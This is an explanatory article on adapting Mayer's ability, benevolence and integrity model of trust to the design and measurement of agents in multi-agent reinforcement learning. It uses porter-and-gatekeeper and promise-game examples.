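# Building and measuring trustworthy agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning with Mayer's ability, benevolence and integrity

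## Background: the trust model and learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In many of its tasks, one agent does well only if another does its part, so it matters which agents can be relied on, and for what. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) presents a model of trust between people that is widely used in organisational psychology. It traces one person's trust in another to the ability, benevolence and integrity that the first perceives in the second. An experimenter who wants agents of differing trustworthiness can use these three qualities both to design the agents and to decide what to measure. The model was developed with employees and managers in mind, however, so applying it to software agents requires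 knowing exactly what it claims.

### What the 1995 definition requires

Mayer and his co-authors published their model in 1995, when many American firms were moving from close supervision to self-directed teams. They argued that trust has to replace supervision where nobody can watch each employee. Their model separates the causes of trust, trust itself and the things people do because they trust, which earlier research had tended to confuse.

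Mayer et al. define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...". The first party is the trustor and the second is the trustee. The trustor is willing to be vulnerable because it expects the trustee to perform a particular action that matters to the trustor, and this willingness holds whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee.

Vulnerability means that the trustor has something important to lose. This condition helps distinguish trust from cooperation. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. The employee appears to trust his colleague, but he perceives little risk and might stop cooperating if the manager left. Vulnerability also distinguishes trust from prediction. Employees can predict that a boss will punish them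 for bringing bad news if she always does so, and this makes them unwilling to bring it.

The clause about monitoring and control has a similar purpose. If the trustor can force the right action, or step in before any damage occurs, its calm is mostly evidence about the controls rather than the trustee. Strict controls can also obscure evidence about the trustee, because people may attribute its good conduct to the controls. *Measuring Trust Inside Organisations* (Dietz and Den Hartog, 2006) makes a similar distinction. According to the summary in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019), the lowest grade on Dietz and Den Hartog's scale is "deterrence-based trust", in which regulation, for instance, limits the other party so much that the trustor perceives no risk, and they count this as distrust.

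Mayer's definition requires only that the willingness to be vulnerable not depend on monitoring, so monitoring may still be possible. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that this differs from the view of some philosophers, who hold that a person who monitors someone can only be disappointed by them, not betrayed, and so does not trust them. Mayer and his co-authors leave monitoring out of the definition of trust and discuss it under behaviour, where they treat it as a sign that the trustor is not taking a risk.

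### From propensity to the risky act

In the model, trustors differ in their propensity to trust, a general willingness to trust others that stays fairly stable across situations. Propensity matters most before the trustor knows anything about a particular trustee, and an extreme propensity produces blind trust. Propensity can also change how much weight the trustor gives to later evidence about the trustee.

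The trustor then forms a view of the trustee's three qualities.

- **Ability** is the group of skills, competencies and characteristics that let a party have influence in some specific domain. The domain is part of the definition. A colleague may deserve trust with a technical analysis and none at all with a telephone call to an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, aside from any egocentric profit motive. It implies an attachment to this trustor in particular. The authors' example is a mentor who helps a protégé although nothing obliges the mentor to help and no outside reward follows.
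- **Integrity** is the trustee's adherence, as the trustor sees it, to principles that the trustor can accept. Both halves count. Someone devoted to profit at all costs follows a principle faithfully, but has no integrity in this sense unless the trustor accepts that principle. Evidence of integrity includes consistent past actions, a sense of justice, and deeds that match words.

Mayer and colleagues hold that ability, benevolence and integrity are related but separable, so each can vary independently and none can stand in for the others. Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. A manager who knows the profession and the company's politics could help him, but her knowledge does not ensure that she will. An honourable manager may lack that knowledge. Even if a manager has both knowledge and integrity, the employee may hesitate to tell her about a mistake, because if she has no attachment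 to him she might use the information to benefit the company at his expense. A kind manager without ability might talk to the wrong person and badly damage his career.

Each quality is also a matter of degree, and so is trustworthiness as a whole. The difficult cases lie in the middle of the scale. For example, a capable manager might treat other people badly but protect one favourite employee, even at others' expense. The employee has good evidence that she is benevolent toward him, but he may wonder how long it will be before she betrays him too. Mayer and his coauthors do not settle whether he will trust her, though they say it depends partly on his propensity to trust. They also leave open how low one quality can fall before the others stop making up for it. They propose only that trust is "a function of" the three perceptions and propensity. They give no equation, so the model does not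 specify whether strengths add up or whether one very low quality cancels the others.

The factors' relative weights also change over time. Newcomers can learn about a manager's integrity from third parties, but they can judge the manager's benevolence toward themselves only through direct dealings. Mayer et al. therefore expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship and benevolence to gain influence later.

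Trust at this stage is only a willingness, and the trustor risks nothing by holding it. Whether the trustor acts also depends on perceived risk, which in this model means the trustor's belief about likely gains and losses, apart from its view of this particular trustee. If trust exceeds perceived risk, the trustor takes the risk, an act called "risk taking in relationship". For example, a supervisor might hand an important account to a subordinate instead of handling it personally. A farmer who plants crops in the hope of rain also takes a risk, but not in a relationship, because there is no other party to trust.

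The last step is a feedback loop in which a good outcome raises the trustor's perceptions of the trustee and a bad outcome lowers them, changing trust at the next encounter. The trustor has to decide which perception to revise, since a mishandled account could result from poor skill, ill will or a broken commitment. Circumstances affect that judgement. Employees who question a middle manager's integrity after an inconsistent decision may stop doing so when they learn that the manager's superiors ordered it.

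### How far the three qualities have separate effects

The mentor case shows that we can imagine one quality without the others. Whether people's trust responds to each quality separately is an empirical question, and some studies had failed to find that it does. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) tested this in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 132 independent samples of adults in task-focused settings. They first computed how strongly the perception of each quality correlates with trust, correcting for unreliable measurement, and then estimated what each perception contributes when the other predictors are held constant.

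| Predictor of trust | Correlation with trust | Samples (people) | Effect with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | .67 | 18 (3,885) | .39 |
| Benevolence | .63 | 20 (3,326) | .26 |
| Integrity | .62 | 35 (7,284) | .15 |
| Propensity | .27 | 10 (1,514) | .12 |

All four separate effects are statistically significant. An effect of .39 means that if two trustors differ by one standard deviation in how able they find the trustee, and agree in everything else, the model predicts a difference of .39 standard deviations in their trust. The three qualities look almost equal in the first column of figures and quite unequal in the last because perceptions of them are correlated. Ability correlates .62 with benevolence and .66 with integrity, and benevolence correlates .68 with integrity. The other two qualities therefore also explain much of the variation in trust that integrity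 seems to explain on its own.

Colquitt and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for that overlap. Questionnaire respondents may struggle to tell the concepts apart, or the concepts themselves may overlap. For example, caring treatment is part of benevolence in the 1995 model, but workplace justice researchers class it as a kind of fairness, which would place it closer to integrity.

The correlation between integrity and trust also depends on whom people are judging, at .67 for leaders and .13 for coworkers. One suggested explanation is that fairness and kept promises stand out more where one party has power over the other. Two agents in a cooperative task resemble coworkers more than a boss and a subordinate, so the low coworker figure counts against applying integrity to them. However, that figure comes from only four samples with widely varying results, so it is a weak reason to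 drop integrity.

Trust correlates .42 with risk taking, such as delegating an important task or choosing not to monitor someone. Mayer and his co-authors assumed that ability, benevolence and integrity influence behaviour only through trust. However, the model fits the pooled data better when ability and integrity also have small direct links to risk taking (.12 and .15, compared with .25 for trust).

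These figures describe how perceptions are related in surveys. Many of the underlying studies measured everything at once, often from the same respondents, which can inflate correlations and cannot show what causes what. The method also tests only additive effects, so it cannot show whether a serious lack of one quality cancels the others, which was the question in the example of the favoured employee.

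### Predictability as a fourth quality

Dietz and Den Hartog added predictability to ability, benevolence and integrity, and Toreini and colleagues call the enlarged version ABI+. In their account, predictability reinforces the other three perceptions and draws attention to trust that has to last through a continuing relationship. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, describe predictability as consistency or regularity of behaviour, distinct from ability. A colleague who is always late by the same amount, for example, is predictable. McGrath and colleagues also report that Breuer and co-authors, who combined earlier research with interviews, proposed transparency, the open sharing of information, as a further dimension.

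Whether predictability should count as a separate quality depends on how much of it integrity already covers. The 1995 paper lists consistency of past actions among the grounds for judging integrity, and Colquitt and his co-authors coded scales of consistency and reliability as integrity. But a trustee can be predictable without having good principles, for example if it breaks every promise it makes. The 1995 paper's only objection to predictability was that it is not sufficient for trust, so predictability could still be one quality among four.

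### Agents that learn from reward

Nobody can raise a person's integrity by a fixed amount without changing anything else, but an experimenter can try to do this with a trained agent. The experimenter would then be changing a property of the agent's behaviour rather than someone's perception of the agent.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step in an environment, usually a simulated one. At each step the agent receives an observation, the part of the environment's current state available to it, such as the nearby squares of a grid. It takes an action and the environment changes. The agent then receives a reward, a number calculated by a rule that the experimenter has programmed to score how good the result is for the task.

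The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy. Researchers write it π(a | o), the probability of taking action *a* on observation *o*. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, fixes those probabilities. Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward, in which later rewards usually count for less:

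G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step *t*, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return.

At the start, the policy is close to random. The agent attempts the task many times, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to a higher return than expected more probable. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. Anything the reward leaves out, such as a partner's losses, affects training only if it changes the agent's own return.

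Suppose two agents work in a simulated warehouse. A porter carries crates, and a gatekeeper can open a gate on the shortest route. Each has its own observations and policy, and what happens next depends on what both agents do. If the porter walks to the gate and finds it shut, it has wasted steps it could have used on a longer but open route. The porter's outcome depends on the gatekeeper, much as the supervisor's depends on the subordinate.

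An agent that learns alongside another faces a problem that a single agent does not, because the other agent's behaviour keeps changing. The porter may learn to avoid the gate in the first hour of training, while the gatekeeper is still learning, and go on avoiding it after the gatekeeper has become dependable. Experimenters can work around this by fixing one policy while the other learns. This arrangement also suits the 1995 model, which covers trust in one direction, from one trustor to one trustee, and was not designed to explain how mutual trust develops.

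What the agents learn then depends largely on who receives which reward. Suppose delivering a crate gives a reward of 10 and opening the gate gives −1 for the energy used. In a task with a shared team reward, both agents receive 10 − 1 = 9 for a delivery through the gate. Training pushes the gatekeeper toward opening it, because the gatekeeper also receives the reward for the porter's delivery. In a task with individual rewards, the porter receives 10 and the gatekeeper receives −1. If the encounter ends there, training pushes the gatekeeper toward keeping the gate shut, even though opening it would increase the pair's total reward by 9. Over repeated encounters the result can differ, since the porter may be able to return or withhold favours.

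Mayer and colleagues write that there can be cooperation without trust when the trustee's motives already lead it to behave as the trustor wishes. A shared reward closely matches this case. A gatekeeper on a team reward may still open the gate too late, so the porter has reason to care about its ability. But its help is not evidence of benevolence, because it receives the full reward for that help itself. Individual rewards create a conflict of interest. Concern for the porter, or a promise that would lower the gatekeeper's own reward if kept, can then change what the gatekeeper does.

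## Stating what each dimension means for a policy

Mayer and colleagues define benevolence and integrity by what the trustor perceives in the trustee. An experimenter who trains a gatekeeper can set properties of its policy, but not directly what a porter believes about it, and those beliefs may not match the properties. Translating the definitions to policies therefore requires separating the gatekeeper's properties from the porter's beliefs about them.

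### Separating the property from the belief

Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, proposed a notation for this, intended for teams of people and artificial agents:

T(x, y) = B_x(TW_y(x))

T(x, y) is the trust of trustor *x* in trustee *y*, TW_y(x) is the trustworthiness of *y* toward *x*, and B_x marks a belief *x* holds. Trust is appropriate when *x*'s belief about *y*'s trustworthiness matches *y*'s actual trustworthiness. If *x* lets *y* drive and *y* lacks the skill, *x* has over-trusted *y* and may end up in a crash. If *y* drives well but *x* chooses to walk instead of riding with *y*, *x* has under-trusted *y*.

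In this formula, trustworthiness has the trustor in brackets because benevolence and integrity depend on both the trustor and the trustee. A gatekeeper may care about one porter and not another, and one porter may accept a rule that another rejects, such as serving whoever arrives first. Ability depends only on the trustee, according to Centeio Jorge and her co-authors. An experimenter can therefore state how able a policy is at a task without mentioning the trustor, but must name the trustor when describing the policy's benevolence or integrity.

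The notation's one departure from the 1995 model is that it defines trust as the belief itself, which would be perceived trustworthiness in that model, rather than as the willingness that follows from the belief.

Leeftink, Abbink Spaink and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Model of Trustworthiness*, are more reluctant to treat trustworthiness as a property of the trustee, because it is always attributed by a trustor, who can be wrong. They model only the benevolence that a trustor perceives, and doubt that anyone could evaluate a trustee's actual benevolence. That doubt is reasonable when the trustee is a person. But an experimenter can run a trained policy thousands of times, changing one condition at a time, which gives much better evidence than a single observer's impression.

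### Four decisions for each quality

Turning a quality into something that an experimenter can train and test takes four decisions:

1. Name the trustor, the task and the period.
2. State the quality as a disposition, meaning what the policy tends to do under given conditions.
3. Choose a setting that should produce more or less of that disposition.
4. Choose a measure of behaviour that is separate from the setting.

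For the gatekeeper's benevolence, the trustor is one particular porter, the task is opening the gate, and the period might be the next hundred encounters, with no further training of the gatekeeper. The period matters because the gatekeeper may gain by opening the gate if the porter can return the favour later, in which case its help in early encounters would be weak evidence of concern for the porter. Stopping the training keeps the gatekeeper's disposition from changing during the measurement.

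The disposition could be that the gatekeeper opens the gate for this porter even when doing so lowers its own reward and brings nothing in return. Cecilia Elena Tilli's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, lists similar dispositions. For altruism, Tilli asks how likely an agent is to benefit others at a material loss to itself. For trustworthiness, she asks whether it keeps commitments even at a loss and avoids commitments it may be unable to keep. The loss is essential in both cases because a purely self-interested agent would also help others or keep its word when that was most profitable.

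Tilli also distinguishes capabilities (what an agent can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). In these terms, ability is a capability, and benevolence and integrity are propensities.

An experimenter could set benevolence through the weight that the gatekeeper's training reward gives to the porter's reward, and measure it as the share of encounters in which the gatekeeper opens the gate at a loss to itself. The setting and the measure may not match. If the gatekeeper never discovers during training that opening the gate leads to deliveries, it will leave the gate shut even with a weight of 0.5, and only the measure will reveal the failure.

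The opposite error is also possible. A gatekeeper with a weight of zero might open the gate simply because it has not learned that opening uses energy. Tilli warns that cooperation caused by this kind of strategic incompetence could be falsely reassuring. She recommends examining one property at a time in many different scenarios, which makes it easier to isolate the effects of reasoning ability and task framing.

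### Hidden qualities and observable signs

The difference between a setting and a measure resembles an older distinction between *krypta* and *manifesta*. Krypta are the internal features that make an agent more or less trustworthy, and manifesta are the observable signs of them. Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022), in *Assessing artificial trust in human-agent teams*, apply the distinction to an artificial agent that has to judge a human teammate. They take ability, benevolence and integrity as krypta and propose signs for each:

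- Ability appears in performance, for example time taken or points scored, and in appropriate use of tools.
- Benevolence appears in favouritism, for example when a person helps one agent more than the others. The authors expect it to be hard to observe in a first encounter.
- Integrity appears in commitment (how often the person gives up a task), honesty (how often actions fail to match words) and fairness (how often the person lies to one agent or breaks commitments to it, compared with the treatment of the rest).

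The proposal is based on earlier literature and a preliminary user study. Tielman and co-authors later explored such signs in an online experiment with 54 people.

Some signs can reflect more than one quality. A person might give up a task through lack of commitment or lack of skill. Favouritism and fairness both concern how someone treats one agent compared with others, so a person who protects one teammate at the others' expense could appear both benevolent and unfair. The 1995 paper's case of the manager with a favourite employee presents the same difficulty.

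Participants in the preliminary study also seemed to weigh the points they could earn against the effort required. Centeio Jorge and her co-authors therefore added strategy to the krypta, but left open how an agent could observe it. A participant who helped one agent more often because its requests earned more points would appear to favour that agent. The problem is greater with learned policies, because training shapes all their actions to increase reward. An experimenter can address this by keeping the payoffs the same and changing only the factor relevant to the quality being tested. A test of benevolence toward one porter would give the gatekeeper the same payoffs with two different porters, and a test of integrity would give it the same payoffs with and without a promise.

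Proposed signs are easier to test in artificial trustees, because the experimenter chose the settings and can check whether a sign changes with them. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, suggest a similar check for AI products. They distinguish the attributes that make a model trustworthy from the cues that lead people to trust it, and propose testing a cue by changing the underlying attribute and measuring whether people's trust changes accordingly. An attractive design could fail this test, since it may raise trust regardless of the model's quality.

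Liao and Sundar also recommend cues that take a lot of resources to produce, because a deceptive developer will find them harder to imitate. The same reasoning applies between agents. A porter learns more about a gatekeeper's concern when the gatekeeper gives up reward to open a gate than when it sends a friendly message that takes no sacrifice.

### What existing translations cover

No published study seems to train agents on all three qualities. The closest is *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), by McKee, Bai and Fiske, in which agents learn to collect coins. One setting, an angle, determines how much an agent weighs its partner's reward against its own, with 0° for selfish agents and 45° for prosocial ones. Another, from 0 to 1, makes the agent more error-prone. These settings correspond to benevolence and ability, and nothing in the study corresponds to integrity.

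Their results also illustrate the problem with signs, because a change in ability weakened the visible sign of benevolence although the angle stayed the same. Prosocial agents learned to avoid coins that did not match their own, which selfish agents never did. A higher error setting made both kinds of agent collect fewer coins and made the prosocial agents worse at avoiding mismatched ones.

Other work on reinforcement learning does not separate the qualities. Frattolillo, Brandizzi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Computational Models for Reinforcement Learning in Human-AI teams*, propose a general form for any measure of trust:

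Trust(X | Y, Γ) = f(o_X, a_Y, r, …)

X is the trustor, Y the trustee and Γ the task. The function takes what the trustor observes (o_X), what the trustee does (a_Y) and the immediate reward (r). Optional terms cover the trustor's belief about the trustee and messages in either direction. Frattolillo and colleagues do not specify *f* because it would depend on the application. The messages could include promises, but the formula has no separate terms for the trustee's ability to help and its willingness to do so.

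Frey and Martinez (2024), in *Interpersonal trust modelling through multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, model trust as associative learning, the process by which a brain learns to link one event with another. They report that trust in this sense can speed up learning. Leeftink et al. object that the model reduces trust to learning to follow another agent's behaviour, without evaluating that agent's benevolence and integrity.

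Some researchers reduce trust to a single number. In one part of *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training agents whose interests partly conflict, each agent's trust in another is a number between 0 and 1. It falls at a rate of 0.30 when the other cooperates less than a baseline and rises at 0.10 when the other cooperates more. This can be useful for studying how trust collapses and recovers. But a gatekeeper that withholds help out of indifference would lose as much trust as one that withholds the same help after promising it, so a porter with only this number could not tell whether to ask for a promise next time.

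A division into two parts is more informative. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) presents a logic with separate statements for competence (the belief that another agent can produce a result) and disposition (the belief that it is willing to), and attaches a probability to each belief. The 2022 model of krypta and manifesta has a similar division, with ability under competence and both benevolence and integrity under willingness.

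Two parts may be enough to predict whether a trustee will help in familiar conditions. A third is useful when conditions change, because a gatekeeper that helps only to keep its word will not help without a promise, unlike one that helps out of concern.

| Work | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity | Do agents learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2021) | Existing methods that combine task success, errors and skills | Record of past agreements between the two parties | Similarity in how the parties rank their values | No, a formalisation |
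| Leeftink and colleagues | Knowledge, skills and resources above the trustor's thresholds | How much loss to its own values the trustee is thought to accept | Closeness of the trustee's plan to the trustor's principles | No, hand-written rules |
| *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* | Error setting | Weight on the partner's reward | None | Yes |
| *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* | Belief that the trustee is capable | Part of willingness | Part of willingness | No, a logic |
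| Frattolillo and colleagues | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Proposed framework, no experiment |
| Frey and Martinez | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Yes |

The two works that cover all three qualities describe how a trustor should judge a trustee, so their formulas are closer to measures than to settings. The 2021 formalisation takes its measure of benevolence from earlier work by Urbano and co-authors:

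benevolence = ½ρ + ½(V/n)

V is the cumulative value of past agreements between the two parties, and V/n is their average value, where *n* is the number of agreements. The coefficient ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how that value has changed as agreements accumulated. With ρ = 0.6 and an average value of 0.8, benevolence is 0.7. The measure needs at least two past interactions. It also has no term for what the trustee gave up in the agreements, so a gatekeeper that benefited from every agreement could score as high as one that made sacrifices.

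Centeio Jorge and her colleagues assess integrity by comparing how the trustor and trustee rank their values. If the trustor knows nothing about the trustee's values, it averages other agents' opinions of the trustee's integrity. Similar values make the trustor more likely to accept the trustee's principles, but they do not ensure that the trustee will act on those principles. A gatekeeper could rank honesty as highly as the porter does and still break its promises whenever it benefited from doing so.

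Leeftink and colleagues' model comes closer to behaviour. It is a program for agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, illustrated with a small simulation. A trustee is competent if its knowledge, skills and resources meet the trustor's thresholds for every part of a plan. Benevolence is how much loss the trustor thinks the trustee would accept in each of the trustee's own values. Suppose a gatekeeper's current plan satisfies its interest in saving energy to a degree of 0.8, and opening the gate for a porter would reduce this to 0.5. The porter will expect help only if it thinks the gatekeeper would accept a loss of more than 0.3. An experimenter could turn this directly into a measure by increasing the loss from helping until the trustee stops helping.

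In the model's measure of integrity, a principle is the lowest acceptable level of some value. The integrity score is 1 minus the distance between the required levels and the levels that the trustee's plan achieves. The distance is calculated from squared gaps, so exceeding a requirement lowers the score as much as falling short by the same amount. If the porter requires a safety level of 0.6, a plan that achieves 0.9 and a plan that achieves 0.3 both score 0.7 for integrity. An experimenter who borrowed this measure would do better to count only the shortfalls.

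The two works also differ in how they combine the qualities. Centeio Jorge and colleagues use a weighted sum, in which high ability can make up for a lack of benevolence. Leeftink and colleagues keep three separate results, because different tasks may call for different qualities. Keeping the results separate makes fewer assumptions, since Mayer and his co-authors left open how the qualities should be combined.

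### Whether software can have goodwill or principles

One objection is that a policy has neither goodwill nor principles, because it is a set of numbers that training has adjusted to increase a return. The mentor in the 1995 paper helps a protégé out of attachment, but the gatekeeper's network may contain nothing like attachment. Adding the porter's reward to the gatekeeper's may not resolve the objection, because the gatekeeper would then open the gate to increase its own return. That looks like the profit motive that the definition of benevolence excludes. Centeio Jorge and her co-authors also doubt that benevolence will develop between people and agents as it does between people.

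One response is to replace the qualities with others that suit machines better. As Liao and Sundar recount, Lee and Moray adapted the three qualities to automation as performance, process and purpose, which Lee and See later used in an influential model of trust in automation. Performance (ability) is what the automation does, process (integrity) is how it operates, and purpose (benevolence) is why someone developed it. For Liao and Sundar, an AI system's benevolence therefore lies in its developers' intentions, such as whether they meant it to serve users and protect their privacy.

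There is some evidence that people think of AI products this way. In *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds. The users judged the app's ability mostly from their own experience with it. They believed in its integrity because they respected its developers at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, although they did not know how the app worked. They believed in its benevolence because they thought well of the birding community that they and the developers belonged to.

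Attributing benevolence to the designer makes sense for a product such as Merlin, but it does not distinguish agents within an experiment. An experimenter might train a selfish gatekeeper and a helpful one for the same study. The designer's benevolence would be the same for both, yet a porter would have reason to rely on only the helpful one.

For this purpose, ability, benevolence and integrity are better defined functionally, by what a policy does under stated conditions, which doesn't require claiming that the policy has feelings or convictions. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) note that a person taking a normative approach to trust might judge these qualities solely from an agent's behaviour. A functional definition supports predictions only if the disposition it describes is stable, reappearing in new scenarios and with different payoffs. The disposition must also be testable, so some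 possible behaviour has to count as evidence that the policy lacks it.

The problem of the profit motive becomes easier if we distinguish the agent's task reward from its training objective. The task reward covers what happens to the agent itself, such as the energy the gatekeeper uses. The training objective may also include what happens to the porter. A gatekeeper is benevolent in the functional sense if it gives up some of its own task reward for the porter's benefit, even though doing so increases its training objective. Similarly, a mentor may take satisfaction in helping and still be acting without any outside reward.

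The functional definition gives no grounds for blaming a gatekeeper or for saying that it has betrayed anyone. It also covers only the trustee's half of integrity, which is adherence to a principle. The other half, whether the trustor finds that principle acceptable, depends on the trustor, so the experimenter has to stipulate it, for example by assuming that the porter wants promises kept.

### What the task must contain

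A task can reveal these dispositions only if it gives the trustee suitable choices. The trustor must also lose something real if it relies on the trustee and the trustee fails. Kim and colleagues point out that without this vulnerability, a study measures confidence rather than trust. Frattolillo and colleagues suggest creating it in reinforcement learning by giving each trustor its own reward, which depends on what the trustee does.

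The trustor also needs an alternative to relying, with a known value, or its reliance is not a choice. Refusing to rely should also carry a penalty, because a task that punishes only misplaced trust can make constant suspicion look like good judgement. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents play a game in which they decide how much of a limited budget to spend on checking their teammates, and both misplaced trust and indecision can kill them. The agent that never formed trust lost in every adverse scenario, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision.

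The trustee must have something to gain by not helping. Some designers remove this conflict. *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (2022) describes a system whose agents all serve one global goal, and adopts a "benevolence assumption" because the lack of conflict simplifies the design. This is sensible engineering, but an experimenter cannot measure benevolence in a system that assumes it.

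A shared team reward has the same effect. Let *w* be the weight that the gatekeeper in the warehouse example puts on the porter's reward. With individual rewards, opening the gate is worth 10*w* − 1 to the gatekeeper. It opens the gate if *w* is above 0.1 and keeps it shut if *w* is below that, so its behaviour reveals something about *w*. With a team reward, opening the gate is worth 9 + 9*w*, which is positive even when *w* is zero. A selfish gatekeeper and a devoted one will both open the gate, so we cannot distinguish them by observing their behaviour in this task. The task cannot reveal integrity either, because the gatekeeper has nothing to gain by breaking a promise to open the gate.

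Testing integrity requires a chance to make a promise and a temptation to break it. The experimenter also needs encounters without a promise for comparison, because a trustee that keeps its promise may have intended to help anyway. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had a robot break a promise to a human player in a competitive game, then present the breach as a failure of either competence or integrity. Either explanation can fit the same broken promise, so the experimenter must also know whether the trustee tried to keep it.

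The trust game, a common task, meets only some of these conditions. *Towards Machines that Trust* (2023) uses reinforcement learning in this game, in which one player can hand money to another, who decides how much to return. The first player can lose money, and the two players' interests conflict. But in the standard game, returning money takes no skill and the players make no promises, so the game does not test ability, or integrity in the sense of keeping promises.

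### The rules of a worked example

The following game, invented for illustration, meets all these conditions. A trustor can work alone for 2 points or rely on a trustee. If the trustor relies on the trustee, the trustee can either help or take a private item. Helping succeeds with probability *p*.

| What happens after the trustor relies | Trustor receives | Trustee receives |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee helps and succeeds | 6 | 2 |
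| The trustee helps and fails | 0 | 0 |
| The trustee takes the item | 0 | 3 |

Before the trustor decides, the trustee may promise to help. The trustee knows *p*, puts weight *w* on this trustor's reward, and incurs an internal penalty *c* if it takes the item after promising to help. Ability is *p*, benevolence is *w*, and integrity is *c*, assuming the trustor accepts the principle of keeping promises.

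The expected value of helping is 2p for the trustee itself plus 6p for the trustor, weighted by *w*. This adds up to p(2 + 6w). Taking the item is worth 3, less *c* if there was a promise. The trustee therefore helps when

p(2 + 6w) > 3 − c

and leaves out *c* if it made no promise.

A trustee with *w* = 0 and *c* = 0 always takes the item, because helping can never bring it more than 2. A trustor that relies on it gives up the 2 points it could have earned alone. If *p* is 0.8 and *w* rises to 0.5, helping is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the trustee helps whether or not it has promised to, and the trustor expects 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points. If instead *w* stays at 0 and *c* is 2, helping is worth only 1.6. The trustee then takes the item if it has not promised to help, because 1.6 is less than 3, but helps if it has promised, because 1.6 is more than 3 − 2 = 1.

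Because the trustee knows *p*, its ability also affects whether it tries to help. With *w* = 0.5 and no promise, it helps only if 5*p* > 3, or *p* > 0.6. If the experimenter lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.5 without changing *w*, the trustee stops helping. A trustor that sees only the results may infer that the trustee has lost its benevolence.

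## Setting an agent's ability

In the worked example, the experimenter chooses *p*, the chance that the trustee's help succeeds. The experimenter can't set *p* directly in a trained policy, so making a gatekeeper weaker means changing something else, such as how long it trains or what it can see, and then measuring the resulting *p*. Gatekeepers weakened in different ways can have the same *p* but make different mistakes, and the kind of mistake affects how well a porter can learn when to rely on the gatekeeper.

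### Five ways to make an agent less able

The easiest method is to stop training early. Experimenters usually save copies of a policy as it trains, and an early copy can serve as the weaker agent. A half-trained gatekeeper will often cope with common situations but fail in rare ones, such as two porters arriving at once. It also tends to repeat its mistakes when the same situation returns, so a porter could learn when to avoid the gate. Human novices often fail in this way too. But stopping early can also make the gatekeeper less helpful. If its training reward includes a weight on the porter's reward, an early copy may not have learned to act on that weight yet. Success can also fall for a while during training, so it is safer to choose copies by their measured success than by their age.

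A second method leaves the policy unchanged and, with probability ε (epsilon), replaces its chosen action with a random one, as in the coin-collecting study by McKee, Bai and Fiske. This is precise, but the same ε can mean different levels of ability in different tasks. Suppose there are five possible actions, one of which is right at each step, and ε is 0.1. A policy that always chooses correctly then acts correctly with probability 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92. If a task takes three correct actions in a row, the agent succeeds 78% of the time, and if it takes ten, 43%. If the agent can undo a wrong step, the noise mostly slows it down.

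Random actions are the clearest case of mere noise. The gatekeeper is as likely to slip in an empty corridor as at a crowded gate, and a slip in one encounter doesn't help the porter predict where the next will happen. Some slips may look like ill will, for example if the gatekeeper shuts the gate just as the porter reaches it.

Hiding observations reduces the information an agent has, rather than how well it acts on that information. A gatekeeper that cannot see the left-hand approach may fail every porter who comes from the left but none who comes from the right. If the experimenter hides the left side from the start of training, the gatekeeper may learn to compensate, perhaps by opening the gate at regular intervals. If the experimenter hides it only after training, the network receives inputs unlike any it trained on, and its actions may become arbitrary even in easy situations.

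An experimenter can also limit what the agent can physically do in the game. *Developing Targeted Communication through a Trust Factor in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Di Rienzo, Frattolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents move around a grid collecting food. Each agent and piece of food has a level, and agents can collect a piece only if their combined levels are at least as high as its level. If we lower an agent from level 2 to level 1, it and a level-2 partner can still collect level-3 food but not level-4 food. The agent may still make decisions as well as before, and its partner can predict which food is out of reach. But an agent that trained at level 2 may keep attempting level-4 food after the change. Retraining it at level 1 gives it a chance to learn its limits, which brings it closer to the trustee in the worked example,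 who knows *p*.

These methods affect different parts of what Leeftink and colleagues call competence. Early stopping mainly lowers skill, hidden observations lower knowledge, and capacity limits lower resources. Longer training, fuller observations and greater capacity can raise these instead, but random actions will rarely improve a well-trained policy.

The last method, training the agent on only some parts of a task, comes closest to the 1995 definition, which treats ability as specific to a domain. The agent should do well on the parts it has practised. It may act almost at random on the other parts, so the experimenter has to decide whether the agent should attempt them.

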